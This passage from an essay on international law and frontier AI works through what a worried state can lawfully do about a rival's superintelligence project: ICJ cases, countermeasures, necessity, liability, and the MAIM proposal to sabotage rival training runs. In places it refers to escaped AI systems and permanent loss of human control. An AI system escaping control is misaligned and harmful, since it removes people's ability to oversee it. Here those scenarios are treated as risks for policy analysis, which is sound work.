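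### Courts and advisory opinions

The ICJ can decide a dispute between states only if both have consented. A state can consent to a particular case, join a treaty that gives the Court jurisdiction over disputes, or accept the Court's jurisdiction generally in advance. The United States withdrew its general acceptance in 1985, during the *Nicaragua* case, and the People's Republic of China has never given one. Neither the Biological Weapons Convention nor the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives the Court jurisdiction. State B would have a better chance against Britain, which accepts the Court's jurisdiction with reservations and is home to Google DeepMind.

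Even when an obligation is owed to all states, the Court cannot rule on the lawfulness of a state's conduct without that state's consent. In 1995 it refused to decide Portugal's case against Australia over East Timor because it would first have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented. State B would probably meet the same obstacle if it sued a friendlier country for supplying L with chips and had to prove that State A had broken the law.

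An advisory opinion does not require State A's consent. Article 96 of the UN Charter allows the General Assembly to ask the ICJ any legal question, and no state can veto the request. In 1994 the Assembly voted 78 to 43, with 38 abstentions, to ask about nuclear weapons, although most nuclear powers opposed the request. The Security Council can also ask, but the United States or China could block it. Other UN bodies may ask only if the Assembly has authorised them, and only about their own work. In 1996 the Court declined to answer the World Health Organization's question about nuclear weapons because it fell outside that organisation's activities.

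State B could therefore copy Vanuatu's climate campaign. It might ask the Assembly to request an opinion on what states must do to prevent significant harm from frontier AI systems developed under their jurisdiction, and on the consequences if they fail. The opinion would not bind State A, but it could establish whether the duty to prevent harm covers AI. Governments could then take countermeasures with less risk of being wrong.

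The climate opinion took 28 months from request to delivery, and L could train several generations of models in that time. The Court might also give an unhelpful answer. Opponents of nuclear weapons hoped for a clear prohibition in 1996 but did not get one, and nuclear states have quoted the opinion in their favour ever since. State B would do better to ask about prevention and regulation, where the law supports its position, than to ask whether building superintelligence is forbidden.

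### If State A has breached nothing

Suppose instead that State A has assessed L's work carefully and regulates it well, or that a court decides that the duty to prevent harm does not cover AI. State B then has no right to take countermeasures, however frightened it is.

State B can still protest, and it can take unfriendly measures that breach no obligation, which lawyers call retorsion. It could recall its ambassador, stop aid to State A, refuse visas to L's researchers or keep L's products out of government offices. It needs no legal justification for these measures.

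People often call such measures sanctions, but that word also covers measures that breach an obligation. Suppose State B makes machines that L's chip suppliers need. If no treaty requires State B to export them, it can stop. But World Trade Organization rules generally prohibit export bans, so if they apply, State B would have to rely on an exception, such as the one for essential security interests. A country that controls part of the chip supply chain may therefore be able to slow L down considerably without accusing State A of a wrongful act, but most countries have no such leverage.

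The UN Security Council can also act without finding that anyone has broken the law. If it decides that a situation threatens international peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. In practice, neither the United States nor China would let it do so against its own AI industry.

State B could also use force in self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter if an armed attack occurs. Training a model is not an armed attack. If State A used the finished system to crash State B's aircraft or blow up its refineries, State B could respond with necessary and proportionate force. An escaped system that nobody had ordered to attack is a harder case, because self-defence normally requires an attacker.

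Many governments accept that a state may also act against an armed attack that is about to happen. They often cite the *Caroline* incident of 1837, when British forces entered American territory and destroyed a ship supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Using force against L's training run would not meet this test, because nobody knows whether the run will produce a superintelligence, or whether State A would use one to attack.

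Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor is a closer precedent. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A data centre that might one day produce a dangerous system would justify force even less, because it also runs ordinary commercial services.

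### Necessity

State B may also be able to plead necessity, even if State A has done nothing wrong. Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility allows this plea if breaching an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. In 1967 the oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground outside British waters and threatened the coast of Cornwall. After other attempts had failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no state protested.

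Governments have also abused necessity, as Germany did when it invoked it to invade Belgium in 1914. The Commission therefore drafted Article 25 in the negative, so that a state may not rely on necessity unless it meets every condition.

The leading case is again *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. Hungary had suspended work on the dams in 1989, partly because it feared for Budapest's drinking water, and pleaded necessity. The ICJ accepted that necessity is part of customary law and set out five conditions:

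- The state must be protecting an essential interest.
- A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest.
- Breaching the obligation must be the only means of protecting it.
- The breach must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which the obligation is owed.
- The state must not have contributed to the situation.

The Court rejected Hungary's plea of necessity. It accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest, but found that the dangers were too uncertain, that Hungary had other ways of dealing with them, and that Hungary had helped to bring the situation about.

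Suppose State B bans the export of chip-making machines in breach of a trade treaty. It could easily show that its population's survival is an essential interest and that extinction would be a grave peril, but it would struggle to show that the peril is imminent. The Court said that a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is already clear that the peril is "certain and inevitable". According to the commentary, some scientific uncertainty is acceptable as long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. Experts still disagree about whether superintelligence is dangerous at all, so the evidence does not yet meet that standard.

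State B would also have to show that it had no other lawful means, even costlier or less convenient ones, including cooperation with other states. That would be difficult if it had never sought negotiations or an advisory opinion. State B's own contribution to the danger matters too. If it had spent years racing State A to superintelligence, it could hardly plead necessity when State A was about to win. Kenya could plead necessity more convincingly, but it has much less power to slow L down.

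Necessity also does not excuse force against State A. The commentary leaves that question to the rules on the use of force. Even if State B's plea of necessity succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether State B must compensate State A for its losses.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues expect powerful states to go much further. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks that degrade training runs, and could eventually strike data centres. Fear of sabotage is supposed to deter any state from making such a bid. Hendrycks and colleagues think the AI powers are already in this situation, because such projects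 are fairly easy to sabotage.

| State B's action | If State A is in breach | If State A is not in breach |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses visas to L's researchers, where no treaty forbids this | Lawful | Lawful |
| Suspends a treaty obligation to State A | Lawful if it meets the conditions for countermeasures | Wrongful unless necessity applies |
| Secretly corrupts a training run, with no physical damage | Possibly a lawful countermeasure, but hard to justify | Probably wrongful, though states disagree |
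| Destroys a data centre with a missile or cyberattack | Unlawful, except in self-defence or with Security Council approval | The same |

A breach by State A does not affect whether State B may use force, because countermeasures cannot include force. The breach matters most for covert sabotage. If State A had unlawfully left L unsupervised, State B might argue that corrupting a training run was a proportionate way to make State A act. The damage might be reversible, since L could restart from a saved copy.

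But State B would normally have to warn State A first, which would give L time to protect the run. Britain's attorney general said in 2018 that Britain did not consider itself always obliged to give such notice when responding to covert cyber operations. State B could also rely on the exception for urgent measures. It would still have to stop once State A complied, but MAIM is meant to prevent any rival from gaining a monopoly, so State A could remain a target even if it supervised L perfectly.

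If State A is not in breach, states that treat sovereignty as a rule protecting computer systems would probably consider even non-violent sabotage unlawful. Britain holds that no such separate rule exists, so on its view State B might break no rule by slowing a training run, unless the operation was coercive enough to count as intervention. If the sabotage is wrongful, State A becomes the injured state and may take countermeasures against State B. If State B bombs a data centre, State A may also be entitled to defend itself by force. MAIM could therefore put the state that started the race in the stronger legal position.

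Rivals could lawfully threaten to end cooperation or cut off supplies, but threatening to bomb a laboratory because it is ahead would breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. A government that believed its survival was at stake might ignore these rules. Such thinking is not new, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite proposals for preventive attacks on Soviet and Chinese nuclear programmes. Some of their suggestions for keeping MAIM stable are lawful, such as making data centres more transparent and building them far from cities. States could also agree by treaty that each may disable the others' prohibited training runs. Consent would then make non-violent interference lawful within the agreed limits.

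### Paying for harm from lawful activities

If State A has breached no obligation and L's system still causes a disaster, State B will want compensation, but the law of state responsibility covers only wrongful acts. The International Law Commission has worked on this gap since 1978. *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023) describes that work, which Pemmaraju led from 1997 to 2006.

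The first Special Rapporteur, Robert Quentin-Baxter, wanted states to regulate dangerous activities without prohibiting them and to share the cost when something went wrong. His successor, Julio Barboza, initially proposed that the state where an activity took place should be strictly liable, meaning it would have to pay even if it had taken every precaution. Governments and members of the Commission objected that a state should not have to pay for harm from lawful activities. By 1996 Barboza had proposed instead that the company should be liable without fault, and the state only if it had failed in its own duty of care.

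Developing countries also objected to making host countries answer for risks that foreign companies managed, and understood much better than the hosts did. They raised this objection after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, at a plant controlled by the American company Union Carbide. The same problem would arise if L trained its models in a rented data centre in a poorer country.

The Commission eventually dealt with prevention and compensation separately, finishing the Articles on Prevention in 2001 and adopting principles on the allocation of loss in 2006. Under these principles, states should ensure prompt and adequate compensation for victims of cross-border damage from hazardous activities. States should normally make the operator liable without proof of fault and require it to carry insurance or other financial security. If these measures don't provide enough compensation, the state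 should ensure that additional money is available.

State A could pass a law now applying this to L. But the principles are not binding and are worded as recommendations, so State B could not recover money from State A merely because State A had ignored them.

Space law imposes the strict state liability that the Commission could not get governments to accept as a general rule. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, even if a private company built and launched the object. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor, *Cosmos 954*, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent nearly 14 million Canadian dollars on the search and clean-up, and claimed about 6 million. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million in full settlement,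 without admitting liability.

Under an AI treaty on this model, State B would not have to prove that State A had been careless, but it would still have to prove that L's system caused the damage. That may be harder than identifying pieces of a Soviet satellite. The *Cosmos* settlement also suggests that a powerful state might pay only part of the amount claimed.

Walton's *Duties Owed* (2017) argues that customary law already imposes a similar kind of liability for cyberattacks. It focuses on state-sponsored attacks that are too minor to count as force or unlawful intervention. Its main example is the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which destroyed about 3,000 computers and was blamed on North Korea by the United States. Walton derives liability from a customary duty to prevent and redress cross-border harm. Liability would arise from the harm itself, once the harm was serious enough and the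 victim had proved its cause.

Her argument would help State B because it could cover an accident that State A had taken every reasonable step to prevent, and it is not limited to physical damage. But L's systems are not state-sponsored attacks, so State B would have to extend the argument to cover them. Pemmaraju's history is also evidence against it. If custom already required states to pay for cross-border harm even when they were not at fault, governments would have had less reason to resist Barboza's proposal that they do so.

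Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for models in vaccine compensation schemes, nuclear liability, financial regulation and environmental law. She considers strict liability and shared compensation funds, which would pay victims without first working out which of several companies was at fault. This would help when, for example, a firm in South-East Asia builds a faulty medical chatbot on an American company's model. Tran doubts that states will readily agree on such a system while they compete for AI dominance, and she does not propose a specific design.

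These schemes would be useful for accidents like the release of toxic gas in State B. Strict liability would also encourage L to be careful, and insurers might refuse to cover a training run until L had made it safer.

They cannot deal with a disaster that nobody survives, because no one would be left to compensate or to hear a claim. Even a smaller catastrophe could cost far more than L is worth. Once a company faces losses that would bankrupt it, the threat of larger damages gives it no further reason to be careful. Tran notes that catastrophic AI harm could exceed any single state's capacity to remedy it, so State A might be unable to pay either. A permanent loss of human control would be just as hard to compensate, since money could not restore that control.

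The ICJ recognised this limit in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*. It concluded that states must be vigilant and prevent environmental damage because such damage is often irreversible and reparation can do only so much about it.
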